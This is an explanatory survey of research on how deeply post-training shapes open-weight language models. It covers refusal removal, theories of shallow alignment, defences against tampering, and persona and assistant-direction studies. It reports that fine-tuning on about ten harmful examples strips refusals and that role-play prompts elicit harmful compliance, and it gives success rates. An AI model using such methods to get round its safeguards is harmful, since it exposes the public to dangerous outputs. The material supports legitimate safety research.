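# Shallow refusals and lasting persona traits in fine-tuned open-weight models

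## What post-training adds to a base model and what undoing it would mean

An open-weight language model is one whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Anyone who has the weights can also change them, and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a paper on the governance of open-weight models, includes the freedom to modify and fine-tune a model in its definition of the term. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further, usually on far less data than was used to create it.

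Developers train most open-weight chat models first to predict text and then to act as an assistant, a helpful character that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. People who download the weights may want a different character, or one with different values, and researchers disagree about how much of the assistant these users can remove. Refusals seem to disappear with very little further training, but the assistant's tone of voice, its way of describing itself and its habit of giving the same few answers may remain.

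### How developers make the model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It assigns a probability to every possible next token based on the tokens so far. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights, or parameters, to make each actual next token more probable. The K2 Team's *K2-Horizon* (2026) documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence. The team pretrained the largest, which has 375 billion parameters, on 15.1 trillion tokens of web text, code, mathematics, scientific literature and multilingual text. Pretraining takes most of the computing power and gives the model most of its knowledge.

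Mid-training, the last stage of pretraining, produces the base model. It keeps the same objective but switches to selected data. The largest K2 model was trained on another 1.9 trillion tokens at this stage, weighted towards long documents, reasoning, code and instruction following. The data also included transcripts of AI agents at work, in the chat format of the finished assistant, so the model is trained on some assistant-style data before post-training starts.

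Post-training turns a base model into an assistant, and a model released after post-training is called an instruct model. Nathan Lambert, who helped build the Olmo models at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), describes three post-training methods in his RLHF Book. One is supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate good answers to example prompts. Each training step makes the next token of the example answer a little more probable.

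Preference optimization starts from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked by a person or another model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these pairs to train a separate reward model, which gives every answer a score r. They fit the scores so that the probability of answer A beating answer B equals σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of two points means that A wins about 88% of the time. Developers then train the assistant to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model it started as. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and adjusts the assistant's weights so that the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one. In *Lecture 1* of his course on the subject,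 Lambert estimates that DPO gets about 80% or more of the final performance and costs far less to run.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards is the newest of the three. It rewards the model when its answer passes a check, for instance when its solution to a math problem is correct.

SFT and preference optimization probably change a model in different ways. SFT trains on one token at a time and mostly teaches the question-and-answer format. Preference optimization trains on whole answers and also teaches the model what to avoid. Lambert credits it with the warm, engaging manner that people now expect of a chatbot, so it is a plausible cause if a persona persists through further training.

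Post-training recipes vary a lot. OpenAI's InstructGPT, which set the pattern in 2022, used SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning, with roughly 10,000 example answers and 100,000 comparisons. Two years later, Ai2's Tülu 3 used about a million of each. The K2 team reversed the order for its largest model. It trained five copies by reinforcement learning, each in its own domain, merged their weights into one model, and only then applied SFT. An "SFT checkpoint" can therefore be an early version of the assistant or close to the final one, depending on the model family.

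Post-training is small compared with pretraining. SFT on the largest K2 model used 330 billion tokens, about 2% of the pretraining count. Lambert estimates that post-training took about 5% of the total compute for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, and expects post-training's share to grow. But a small amount of training can change behaviour a great deal, and nobody can tell from the amount alone how hard its effects are to reverse.

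### Which checkpoints developers release

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at some point in training. Some developers publish the whole series. *K2-Horizon* comes with 380 checkpoints covering every stage. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar release, from pretraining through SFT and DPO to reinforcement learning, and *Apertus 1.5* (2026) has a separate download for each stage of post-training. With these releases, researchers can test for a trait before and after each stage to see which one introduced it.

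Commercial developers usually offer less, though some release base models. Mistral released all three sizes of Ministral 3 in base, instruct and reasoning versions, according to The Decoder's *Paris-based Mistral releases Large 3, a major new open source AI model*. DeepSeek lists a base version of V4-Flash beside the post-trained one. The models in OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* were already post-trained. Lambert writes in Interconnects' *Teaching Everyone to Fish for Tokens* that fewer and fewer open-model builders release base models. New base models still appear. In *Introducing Olmicro*, Wiggers (2026) announced five from Ai2 at the end of November, though the largest has only 2.7 billion parameters.

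It can also be unclear which base model an instruct model was trained from. *Coopshift* (2026), a study of cooperation between language models, compares base, SFT and preference-trained checkpoints from seven model families. For one of them, InternLM2, the developers had released two plausible base models, and the SFT model was trained from the one without extra pretraining. Anyone who compares an instruct model with the wrong base model will blame post-training for differences it didn't cause.

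### The same prompt before and after

In a harmless example, Lambert prompts Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". The model completes it with George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a senator from Arizona, some dated news items, what looks like a search query about plant breeders' rights, and an encyclopedia line about the year 2009. Ai2's post-trained counterpart, Tülu 3 405B (in full, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 405B*), answers in two sentences that Bush was president and served two terms, from January 2001 to January 2009, then stops.

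Both models have the fact. Post-training added the treatment of the text as a question, and a sense of when the answer is over.

Sometimes the base model gives no answer. University of New Mexico's *How language models are trained* (2026) reports that when Ministral-3-8B Base was given the instruction "List three causes of World War I.", it continued the text as a page from a homework-help website, with user numbers and timestamps from 2013, and never got to a cause. The instruction looked like the top of such a page, so the model wrote the rest.

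The New Mexico group had to bypass the usual chat interface and give the base model plain text to get this output. An instruct model normally receives its input inside a chat template, a fixed set of markers that show where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins. A trait that shows up inside the template may not appear in plain text.

### LoRA, the cheap way to change a model

Full fine-tuning updates every weight, which takes a lot of memory and compute for a model with tens of billions of them. Most people who adapt open models use methods that need less, and the best known is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). LoRA freezes the original model and trains a small addition to it, as MBZUAI's *Closing the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning* (2026) explains.

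Much of a language model consists of matrices, grids of numbers that turn one list of numbers into another. In the 7-billion-parameter K2 model, those lists are 4,096 numbers long, so a matrix W that maps one such list to another has 4,096 × 4,096 entries, or 16,777,216. LoRA keeps W fixed and trains two thin matrices, B with 4,096 rows and 16 columns, and A with 16 rows and 4,096 columns. Their product BA is the same size as W, and the adapted model uses W + BA. B and A have 65,536 entries each, for a total of 131,072 trainable parameters, or one for every 128 in W. The 16 is called the rank, and it limits how many independent directions the change can take.

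Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer* reports that LoRA matches full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning, even at small ranks. But *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues, 2025) found that the two methods produce weight matrices with very different structure. Two models can thus do equally well on a task and still differ internally, so evidence that LoRA removed some trait, or failed to, doesn't automatically carry over to full fine-tuning.

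### What exactly post-training changes

People often talk about removing "the alignment" or "the assistant" from a model as though it were one thing. It is at least six.

The most visible behavior that post-training adds is refusal, in which a model declines to answer a request that it treats as harmful. A model can refuse harmless requests by mistake. Lambert mentions models that refuse to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, which means stopping a program. Some developers train a helpful-only model, which complies with all requests, for uses such as safety testing.

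Post-training also adds an assistant persona, the character, values and self-description that a model shows by default. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) trained three small instruct models to take on eleven personas, including sarcastic, poetic and malevolent ones. When asked where to buy steroids, the original Llama 3.1 8B gave a flat one-line refusal. The sarcastic version joked about the user's plans to become the next Schwarzenegger and the poetic version mentioned rivers carving stone, but both still declined. A model can therefore take on a new character and still refuse the same request. Whether the original character survives when refusals are removed is a separate question, and it matters more to anyone who hopes to change a model's values.

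A model's self-description, which is what it produces when asked for its name, maker or principles, is part of the persona but can diverge from the rest of it. When asked for a biography of itself, Maiya and colleagues' relaxed version of Llama said its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

Style is the manner and layout of answers, including headings, bold type and bulleted lists. The New Mexico group traces these to example answers and to raters who preferred structured text.

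The last two are harder to see in a single conversation. Post-training can reduce the variety of a model's output. Researchers call it mode collapse when answers concentrate on a few typical ones, as when a person asks for a hundred opening lines to a story and gets a hundred variations on one line. A related property is steerability, the ability to adopt a perspective when instructed to, such as that of a voter from a particular party. Calibration is the agreement between a model's confidence and how often it is right. In a well-calibrated model, answers with 70% confidence are correct about 70% of the time, whether the model states the confidence in words or a researcher computes it from the token probabilities.

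### Four tests of depth

People in this debate use "shallow" and "deep" loosely, and they disagree partly because they are testing different things. Four tests cover most of what they mean by these words.

One test of how deep a trait is measures how many examples, how much computing time or how much money it takes to train the trait away. A trait that a few dollars of fine-tuning can remove is shallow by this test. The result depends on how removal is measured, though, since a model can stop refusing the questions in a benchmark and still refuse others.

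Another is whether the trait returns when the prompt or the format changes. A researcher might drop the chat template, switch languages or tell the model to step out of character. The test works on new traits as well as old ones. When Maiya and colleagues prompted their models to break character, personas that came only from written instructions gave way easily, while the trained ones mostly held, as Lambert, in *Lecture 13*, summarizes the result. (Lambert is one of the paper's authors.)

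A deep trait should also generalize to situations unlike anything in the training data. Someone who trains a model to be honest with customers would also want it to be honest in a scientific report. But fine-tuning on narrow data can also produce broad harmful behaviour, which researchers call emergent misalignment, and this behaviour counts as deep by the same test.

A model may describe itself as cautious and act recklessly, so asking it about its values is weak evidence of what they are. Maiya and colleagues tested behaviour instead. They told each model to choose one of two traits and adopt it without revealing which, had another model judge 25,000 of the responses, and ranked about 150 traits with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Before training, the three models' rankings agreed only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.44. Training them towards the same personas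 changed their behaviour and raised the correlation to 0.87.

The tests can give different results for the same trait. *Open Character Training* used only LoRA to install its personas, which makes them seem easy to add, yet they held up well against hostile prompts. Anyone who claims that post-training is shallow should specify which trait they mean and which test they used.

### Choosing where to start

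Value re-specification means training a released model to hold and act on values other than its developer's. For example, a research group might want an assistant that gives much more weight to animal welfare than its developer intended, and that acts on this in cases nobody wrote examples for. Removing refusals would not be enough, because it would make the model more compliant without giving it new values.

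The group has to choose between a base checkpoint and an instruct checkpoint. An instruct model already has skills from post-training. When Ai2 updated its small OLMoE model and changed little besides the post-training, the average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48. A group that starts from the base model has to do that training itself, and for the largest K2 model the post-training runs alone took 13.3 days.

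The group has three main options, depending on how training shapes a model's values. If post-training changes the model only superficially, the group should take the instruct model, keep its skills and train the new values over the old ones. If post-training leaves a lasting character, the group should start from the base model, because the old assistant's traits will otherwise persist. If pretraining has already settled the values, starting from either checkpoint is too late, and the group has to change the data the model learns from before it becomes an assistant.

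## The case that post-training is a thin layer

On the thin-layer view, a released instruct model is a good enough starting point for training in anyone's values, because post-training leaves the pretrained model intact. During pretraining, the model learned the opinions, characters and ways of arguing found in the writing of millions of people, and post-training only made one character, the assistant, the default. A little more training should make a different character the default.

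The evidence for this view is strong where refusals are concerned and fairly good for many skills. For values there is very little.

### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The best-known version of this view is the superficial alignment hypothesis from *LIMA* (2023). It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities "almost entirely during pretraining", and that alignment teaches it which formats to use with people. (Researchers in this debate use "alignment" sometimes for post-training in general and sometimes for the part that teaches refusals.) If the hypothesis is right, a small set of examples should be enough to align a model. *LIMA* fine-tuned a model on 1,000 varied prompts with answers in one consistent, helpful style, and the resulting model was strong at following instructions.

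*Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) reports a test less favourable to this view. It compares a copy of Llama 3 8B trained on LIMA's 1,000 examples with copies trained on 1,000 examples of a single task, either grade-school maths or questions that take several steps to answer. The task-specific copies did far better on their own tasks. If the base model had only needed to learn a style, the LIMA copy should have done nearly as well.

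Part of the trouble was that nobody had defined "knowledge", "capabilities" or "superficial" precisely. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supplied a definition. They ask how short a computer program can be if it has access to a model's weights θ and must reach a score of at least δ on a task T:

C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P with access to θ ≥ δ }

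The program P might contain a prompt, some compressed training examples or a small set of LoRA weights. Its length in bits measures how much information the adaptation adds to the model. The hypothesis is then that a short program is enough to solve many practical tasks with a pretrained model, even though solving them from scratch would take a very long one.

Before adaptation, the three pretrained models in the study solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of a set of grade-school maths problems. A program of only 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, brought the largest model, Olmo 3 32B, to 72.2%. Instruction following required larger programs, with the best scores taking a little over a megabyte. The checkpoints came from the end of the first pretraining stage, so the instruction data that developers add in mid-training can't account for the result.

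Critics, among whom Vergara-Browne and colleagues count Lambert, had pointed out that performance keeps improving well beyond a few examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is compatible with post-training being a thin layer, because their definition includes a target score δ. A program of about 151 kilobytes took Olmo 3 32B to 78.4% in maths, and much longer programs hardly improved on that. Most of the improvement takes little information, though the last part may need a great deal more.

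By the same method, the pretrained Olmo 3 7B needed about 5 million bits to reach its best maths score, while for the post-trained version anything beyond about 10,000 bits made little difference. Post-training had made skills that were already within reach much easier to access. Some of the difference may come from familiarity with the benchmarks, because the developers had included training data for them in post-training.

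A short program can still matter a great deal. About ninety words of English fit in 545 bytes, enough to state a principle that affects every answer a model gives.

*Represented but misread* (2026) tested the hypothesis by swapping internal states between base and post-trained checkpoints as they judged a text. From the middle of the network onward, swapping the states that represented the text did not change the judgment, as the hypothesis predicts. But post-training had also changed weights in the early layers and how the models drew on the text when processing the question, and these changes affected the quality of the judgment. In some models, including Gemma 3, less information was available at the position where the model answers. The pretrained representation of the text survived, but post-training changed more than the output format.

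### How little it takes to remove refusals

The best evidence for the thin-layer view is how easily fine-tuning removes refusals. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) reported that fine-tuning on ten examples, for less than $0.20, undid the refusals of GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main commercial models. Developers typically used thousands or millions of data points to train such refusals. The fine-tuned model complied with nearly any harmful request, including kinds that the ten examples didn't cover.

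Fine-tuning also weakened refusals when nobody intended it to. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned models on ordinary, harmless instruction data, then gave them 330 harmful requests and had GPT-4 grade the answers. The share of answers with the worst possible grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2 7B Chat. Adding examples of refusals to the ordinary data lowered the GPT-3.5 Turbo figure only to about 20%.

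Evidence from 2026 suggests that newer open models are about as fragile as those older ones, even though developers have had three years to improve them. *RefusalGuard* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2026) repeated the test with ten examples on Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Afterwards the two models refused only 25% to 33% of harmful requests, depending on the benchmark.

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the broadest test, applied nine kinds of tampering to 21 open-weight models of up to 8 billion parameters. It scored answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more compliant, specific and convincing answers. Each altered model had to keep at least 90% of its original score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. All 21 models reached at least 0.74 under at least one kind of tampering, and the undefended models of 7 to 8 billion parameters reached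 0.86 to 0.90.

The requirement about general ability makes this better evidence for the thin-layer view than a count of refusals alone. Without it, the results would include some models that score as harmful but have lost most of their competence. In one such case, Qwen3 8B fell from 59% to 18% on the general test. The models that met the requirement stopped refusing and otherwise kept working.

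Larger models don't seem to resist tampering better. In preliminary runs, Hossain and colleagues got 0.86 for Qwen3 32B and 0.93 for Llama 3 70B Instruct, both higher than the 8-billion-parameter versions under the same kind of tampering. They didn't test the largest open models, which have hundreds of billions of parameters or more.

They also compared base models with their post-trained counterparts after the same tampering. In the Qwen3 family, the post-trained models were generally somewhat less harmful than the base models. In the Llama 3 family, they were generally more harmful, apparently because the instruct models wrote better answers once they complied. If post-training built up a general resistance to tampering, that resistance should appear in both families.

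Fine-tuning on harmless data also still weakens refusals. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, trained two instruct models on a random selection of ordinary instruction data. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 3.2% to 9.8% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 2.1% to 12.7% for Qwen 2.5 7B. These increases are smaller than those Qi and colleagues found in 2023, but the benchmarks differ, so the comparison is weak evidence of progress. Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Faithful Library for Auditing and Repairing Safety Drift*, note that other groups have replicated the effect across open model families, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning.

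### A few tokens deep

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that most of the difference between an aligned model and its base model lies in the first few tokens of the answer, which may explain why ten examples are enough.

They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard way to compare two probability distributions. If the aligned model gives a possible next token t the probability P(t) and the base model gives it Q(t), the divergence is

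D(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) log( P(t) / Q(t) )

with the sum taken over every possible next token. It is zero when the two models agree exactly. Suppose there are only two possible tokens, and the aligned model puts 90% on the first while the base model puts 90% on the second. The divergence is then 0.9 × log 9 − 0.1 × log 9, or about 1.76 with natural logarithms.

Qi and colleagues took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer. At each token position in the answer, they gave the base and aligned models the request and the answer so far, then compared their predictions for the next token. In both model families studied, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B, the predictions diverged widely over the first few tokens but much less after that, so the two models continued a harmful answer similarly once it was under way.

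The openings of the refusals are consistent with this view. Llama 2 7B Chat began 96.1% of its answers to the harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and the aligned Gemma began 96.7% of its answers with "I am unable". So the researchers gave the same kind of opening to base models, which had no refusal training. Without a prescribed opening, the Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When its answer had to start with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1%. For the Gemma base model, it fell from 85.4% to 1.0%. Other refusal openings reduced the rate less, but still brought it below 17% for both models.

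The base model had never been trained to refuse, but its pretraining data included many examples of people declining to do things, so after an apology like that it is likely to continue with a refusal. Post-training can therefore easily make a model look safe by making the opening words of a refusal more likely and relying on pretraining for the rest.

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the probability of its first token multiplied by the probability of the rest, given that token. If training reduces the first probability to zero, the probability of the whole answer is also zero, even if the second is still 1. The model then passes its safety tests but is as likely as before to continue a harmful answer once one has begun.

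Ordinary post-training does nothing to correct this. In SFT, example refusals start at the beginning of the answer, because nobody naturally writes half a harmful answer and then declines. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own answers, and once these nearly always open with a refusal, training almost never reaches the later positions of a harmful answer. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) adds a proof for SFT and DPO. A base model already tends to continue an answer the way it began, and this makes the training signal at late positions very weak. The first update leaves those positions nearly unchanged, so the tendency largely remains and the next update is weak there too.

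This also helps explain why a small amount of fine-tuning can remove the refusals. When Qi and colleagues tracked Llama 2 7B Chat during harmful fine-tuning, the predictions for the first few tokens changed most, and the rate of harmful answers rose from 1.5% to 87.9% after six weight updates. Interpretability research suggests that refusals also depend on a very small part of a model's internal activity.

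### Elasticity

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more general theory, called elasticity, that a fine-tuned model tends to spring back towards what it learned in pretraining. This would apply to any behaviour that developers add with a small dataset.

The theory treats training as data compression. A model that predicts text well can also be used to store it in fewer bits, because a token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/8 takes three. Better predictions on a dataset therefore mean a shorter file. A model of limited size can't compress every dataset equally well, and the total length is shortest when the model favours the larger dataset.

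Now take a large pretraining dataset D₁, a small alignment dataset D₂, and a third dataset D₃ that is much smaller again and represents some later fine-tuning. As D₃ grows, the model gets worse at compressing both of the others. Ji and colleagues prove that, up to a constant factor, it gets worse on D₂ faster than on D₁ by the ratio of their sizes:

k = |D₁| / |D₂|

They compare this to two springs joined end to end. The same force stretches the softer spring further, and a larger dataset corresponds to a stiffer spring. For the largest K2 model, k would be about 46 if SFT is counted as the alignment data. For a model fine-tuned on only a few thousand example answers, it would be far larger.

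The theory leads to two predictions. One, called resistance, is that a pretrained model tends to keep its original distribution, so moving it away should be harder than moving it back. To test this, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned base models and saved three checkpoints along the way. They then trained earlier checkpoints on text generated by later ones (forward alignment) and later checkpoints on text generated by earlier ones (inverse alignment). Across three Llama models and three datasets, inverse alignment had the lower training loss in all 27 comparisons.

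The result is consistent, but some of the gaps are tiny. The largest was 0.2268 against 0.3229, and the smallest was 0.1719 against 0.1721. Training loss also depends on how inherently predictable the target text is, so part of the difference may come from the text the checkpoints wrote rather than any pull towards pretraining.

The other prediction is rebound. Ji and colleagues trained models on between 1,000 and 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour, either positive film reviews or safe conversation, and then on a smaller number of examples of its opposite. Models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour started out better, but they declined faster and ended up worse. The decline later levelled off, which the researchers attributed to resistance as the model neared its pretrained state. Rebound was stronger in models with more pretraining and in larger models, across three sizes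 from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters.

If rebound holds at scale, developers can't make refusals durable just by training on more of them. This is in slight tension with the theorem, because a larger alignment dataset means a smaller k and should make alignment more resistant to later change.

The proof also rests on strong assumptions. It treats all text as binary strings and assumes that a model captures patterns only down to a certain depth, which grows with the model's size. It also assumes that the datasets are independent and that their probabilities follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few items carry most of the weight. Ji and colleagues call the Pareto assumption the theory's main limitation. A more basic worry is that the theorem describes one model compressing all three datasets together, whereas developers train on them in sequence, and the order may matter as much as the amount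 of data.

Bach and colleagues offer some newer support. They sorted harmless training examples by how strongly each one pushed on the model's weights, and found that training on the strongest moved instruct models closer to their pretrained versions and further from their aligned ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the KL divergence from the pretrained model was 0.51 after training on these examples, against 0.68 after training on moderate ones. They also looked for direct signs that the updates pointed back towards the pretrained weights, but found correlations of only 0.18 to 0.41 in the last layer and no sign in the middle layers. Models therefore do seem to drift back towards pretraining, but elasticity explains at best part of this drift.

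The theory also implies a problem for anyone who wants to give a model new values. If they used a small dataset, the next person's fine-tuning would change those values just as easily.

### Thinness as a product of current methods

Refusals may be easy to remove because of how developers train them, not because post-training has to be thin. To test this, Qi and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B Chat extra training on answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully in 57.0% of cases before this training and 4.5% after it. Its general quality fell only slightly, with judges preferring its answers to those of a reference model 49.5% of the time, compared with 51.8% before.

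*ShallowDefend* (2026) departs further from the usual training method by training a model to assess a conversation before deciding how to reply. The aligned and unaligned versions diverge throughout the assessment, and most strongly near the decision, well after the opening words. The concentration of divergence in the first few tokens is therefore a feature of common training methods that developers can avoid.

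Refusals are much harder to preserve when someone fine-tunes a model to remove them. The refusals of Qi and colleagues' deepened model held up better under harmless fine-tuning but still failed after fine-tuning on harmful examples. They did better with a method that keeps the probabilities of the first few tokens close to their original values during fine-tuning. With this method, Llama 2 7B Chat gave harmful answers in 4.6% of cases after fine-tuning on harmful examples, compared with 88.9% after standard fine-tuning.

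RefusalGuard, a more recent method of this kind by Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, penalizes changes to the part of the model's internal activity that carries refusals and leaves the rest free to adapt. After fine-tuning on the same ten harmful examples, attacks on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded at most 2% of the time, against 69% to 75% with ordinary LoRA. Accuracy on grade-school maths was also lower, at 67% instead of 76%.

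But these methods work only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses them. A company that offers fine-tuning on its own servers can require one, but the developer of an open-weight model can't, as Hossain and colleagues point out, so any protection has to be in the weights before release. Most of the seven such defences they tried made almost no difference against strong tampering. TAR lowered the worst score of a Llama 3 8B model by 0.12, but the released version of that model had already dropped from about 45% to 18% on the general test before any tampering.

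Defences worked better against weak tampering. With careful tuning, a defence called Booster cut the score of Qwen3 8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Hossain and colleagues also cite a 2025 review, led by Stephen Casper, which found that developers of defences often claim resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. The best result in tests by other teams was several hundred, which is still far more than six. Developers can probably make refusals moderately durable, but nobody has yet made them durable against a determined person with the weights.

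A group that wants to change a model's values may be happy to keep most of its refusals, unlike someone who wants to strip them out. If so, it would willingly use a method like RefusalGuard. For this group, weakened refusals are mainly a side effect to watch for.

### From refusals to values

A larger weakness in the case is that refusals may be a poor guide to the other effects of post-training. A refusal is unusual because it is close to a yes-or-no decision, comes at the start of an answer, and uses a few stock phrases that any base model can continue. A value such as concern for animal welfare has no fixed opening. It might affect which options a model mentions in a farming plan, which drawbacks it considers, or what it does when two instructions conflict. The token-by-token analysis used only harmful requests, so it can't show where such a trait appears in an answer.

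*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026) provides direct evidence that fine-tuning can weaken refusal without impairing closely related abilities. It reports that harmless fine-tuning of three audio models raised the success rate of harmful requests from single digits to as much as 87%, but the models could still detect harm internally.

Supporters of the thin-layer view can cite this as evidence, since it means that refusals can be removed without disturbing the rest of the model. But post-training may have shaped some of the rest too. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, takes a position that is about right. It accepts that some refusal behaviour is modular, because researchers have traced it to particular components in particular models, but it does not accept that safety as a whole is a filter added at the end, or that post-training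 affects only style. Seth and colleagues also cite work that found no clean separation between the weight changes responsible for safety and those responsible for capability.

None of the experiments behind the thin-layer view measures values. Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested maths, translation and instruction following. Ji and colleagues came closest with their cheerful film reviews, but a cheerful tone is a matter of style. Maiya and colleagues' work on personas gives some reason to expect values to behave differently. Their sarcastic and poetic models took on new characters but still refused the same request, so a model could presumably also lose its refusals and keep its character.

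It is also possible that values are as easy to replace as refusals. If so, the group can start from the instruct model and save a lot of work. But if it releases the result with open weights, anyone may be able to replace the new values using ten examples, for twenty cents.

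## The case that post-training leaves a lasting character

People who think post-training leaves a lasting character can accept most of the case that it is a thin layer, including that refusals are easy to remove and that models learn most of what they know in pretraining. The dispute is over how much else post-training adds. On the lasting-character view, thousands of example answers teach a model what kind of character is answering, and that character then shapes its conduct in situations the examples never covered. A model trained on careful answers about medicine and honest answers about its own mistakes will tend to be careful and honest about tax law too, because the same sort of person would be. A group that wants different values would then have to change a whole character, most of which its own training data doesn't cover.

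There is good evidence that post-training gives a model a character, and that this character affects a surprisingly wide range of its behavior. The evidence that the character survives further training is much weaker.

### The persona selection model

The best-developed version of the view comes from Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*. To predict text well, a model has to learn how many kinds of people and fictional characters talk and act. These learned characters are its personas. Before post-training, the model has no settled idea of what the assistant in a chat transcript is like, and the character could turn out to be helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then counts as evidence. If the example pairs a prompt x with an answer y, personas likely to give that answer gain weight and the others lose it, much as in Bayes' rule:

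P(persona | x, y) ∝ P(y | x, persona) × P(persona)

Suppose a model starts with 90% of the weight on a competent helper and 10% on a saboteur, and is then trained on one piece of code with a hidden security hole. If the helper would write such code 1% of the time and the saboteur 50% of the time, that example raises the saboteur's share to about 85%. These numbers are illustrative, and Marks and colleagues think it is somewhat too strong to say that fine-tuning is only this kind of updating.

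This account can still be used to predict what an example will teach, by asking what sort of person would give that answer to that prompt. In one experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it went on to answer other questions as if it were the 19th century, claiming for instance that the United States has 38 states. In another, they trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to be Pangolin, the model answered in German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. *Story Imprinting* (2026) trained models on stories about pairs of characters with opposing habits, and the assistant picked up the habits of whichever character resembled it more.

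A supporter of the thin-layer view could agree with much of this, since the personas come from pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite a study in which under 1% of the features that researchers could identify inside a model were specific to its post-trained version. Some of the disagreement is therefore about emphasis. But post-training does seem to select which persona the model adopts. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) found that even when developers install a persona during pretraining, it takes post-training to turn it into behaviour.

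The formal statement of the persona selection model also makes a weaker claim than the phrase "lasting character" might suggest. It describes a range of possible assistants, which the conversation can narrow or shift, and includes the possibility that a model may fall out of character altogether.

### The Assistant Axis

If post-training selects a character, researchers should be able to find it inside the model. As a language model processes a token, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers treat this list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and a trait often corresponds to a direction in that space.

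Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the direction that corresponds to the assistant in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They drew up 275 roles, including editor, jester, ghost and hive, and wrote five prompts for each. Every prompt went with the same 240 questions, so each role produced 1,200 answers. After discarding answers that didn't play the role, they averaged the activations over the rest to get one vector per role. They did the same for answers that the model gave as itself. The axis is the difference between the two averages:

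v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role vectors)

They also computed the direction along which the role vectors vary most, without using information about which answers came from the assistant. In all three models, this direction ran from characters such as bards, tricksters and ghosts to analysts, reviewers and consultants. It pointed roughly the same way as v, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 in the middle layer (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). These models therefore seem to distinguish characters mainly by how closely each one resembles the assistant.

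To test whether a direction affects behaviour, the researchers steer the model by adding a multiple of v to its activations at every token and see how its answers change. Without steering, Qwen would take the role of a debugger but still give its name as Qwen, a language model from Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Steered away from the assistant, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. With stronger steering, the models tended to write mystical, theatrical prose, especially Llama and Gemma.

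Steering towards the assistant made the models harder to misuse. Prompts that told them to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests worked 65.3% to 88.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same requests without a character. Steering made the character prompts significantly less successful, mostly because the models engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. A related method, which intervenes only when the activation along v falls below a typical value, cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four tests of ability.

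To see where the axis comes from, Lu and colleagues extracted it from the instruct versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base versions. They gave the base models openings to complete, such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as", and collected 400 completions at each steering strength. When steered towards the assistant, the completions described more therapists and consultants and far fewer people with a spiritual or religious purpose. The self-descriptions mentioned agreeable traits, such as friendliness, kindness and helpfulness, more often. Gemma's self-descriptions also became less extraverted and less neurotic, and Llama's became less open to experience.

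In the base models, then, the direction represents helpful human professionals. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant mostly inherits this human character and acquires other associations, such as being an AI, in post-training. This fits the persona selection model well. It also means that a base model already contains something like the assistant's personality, though only as one of many personalities.

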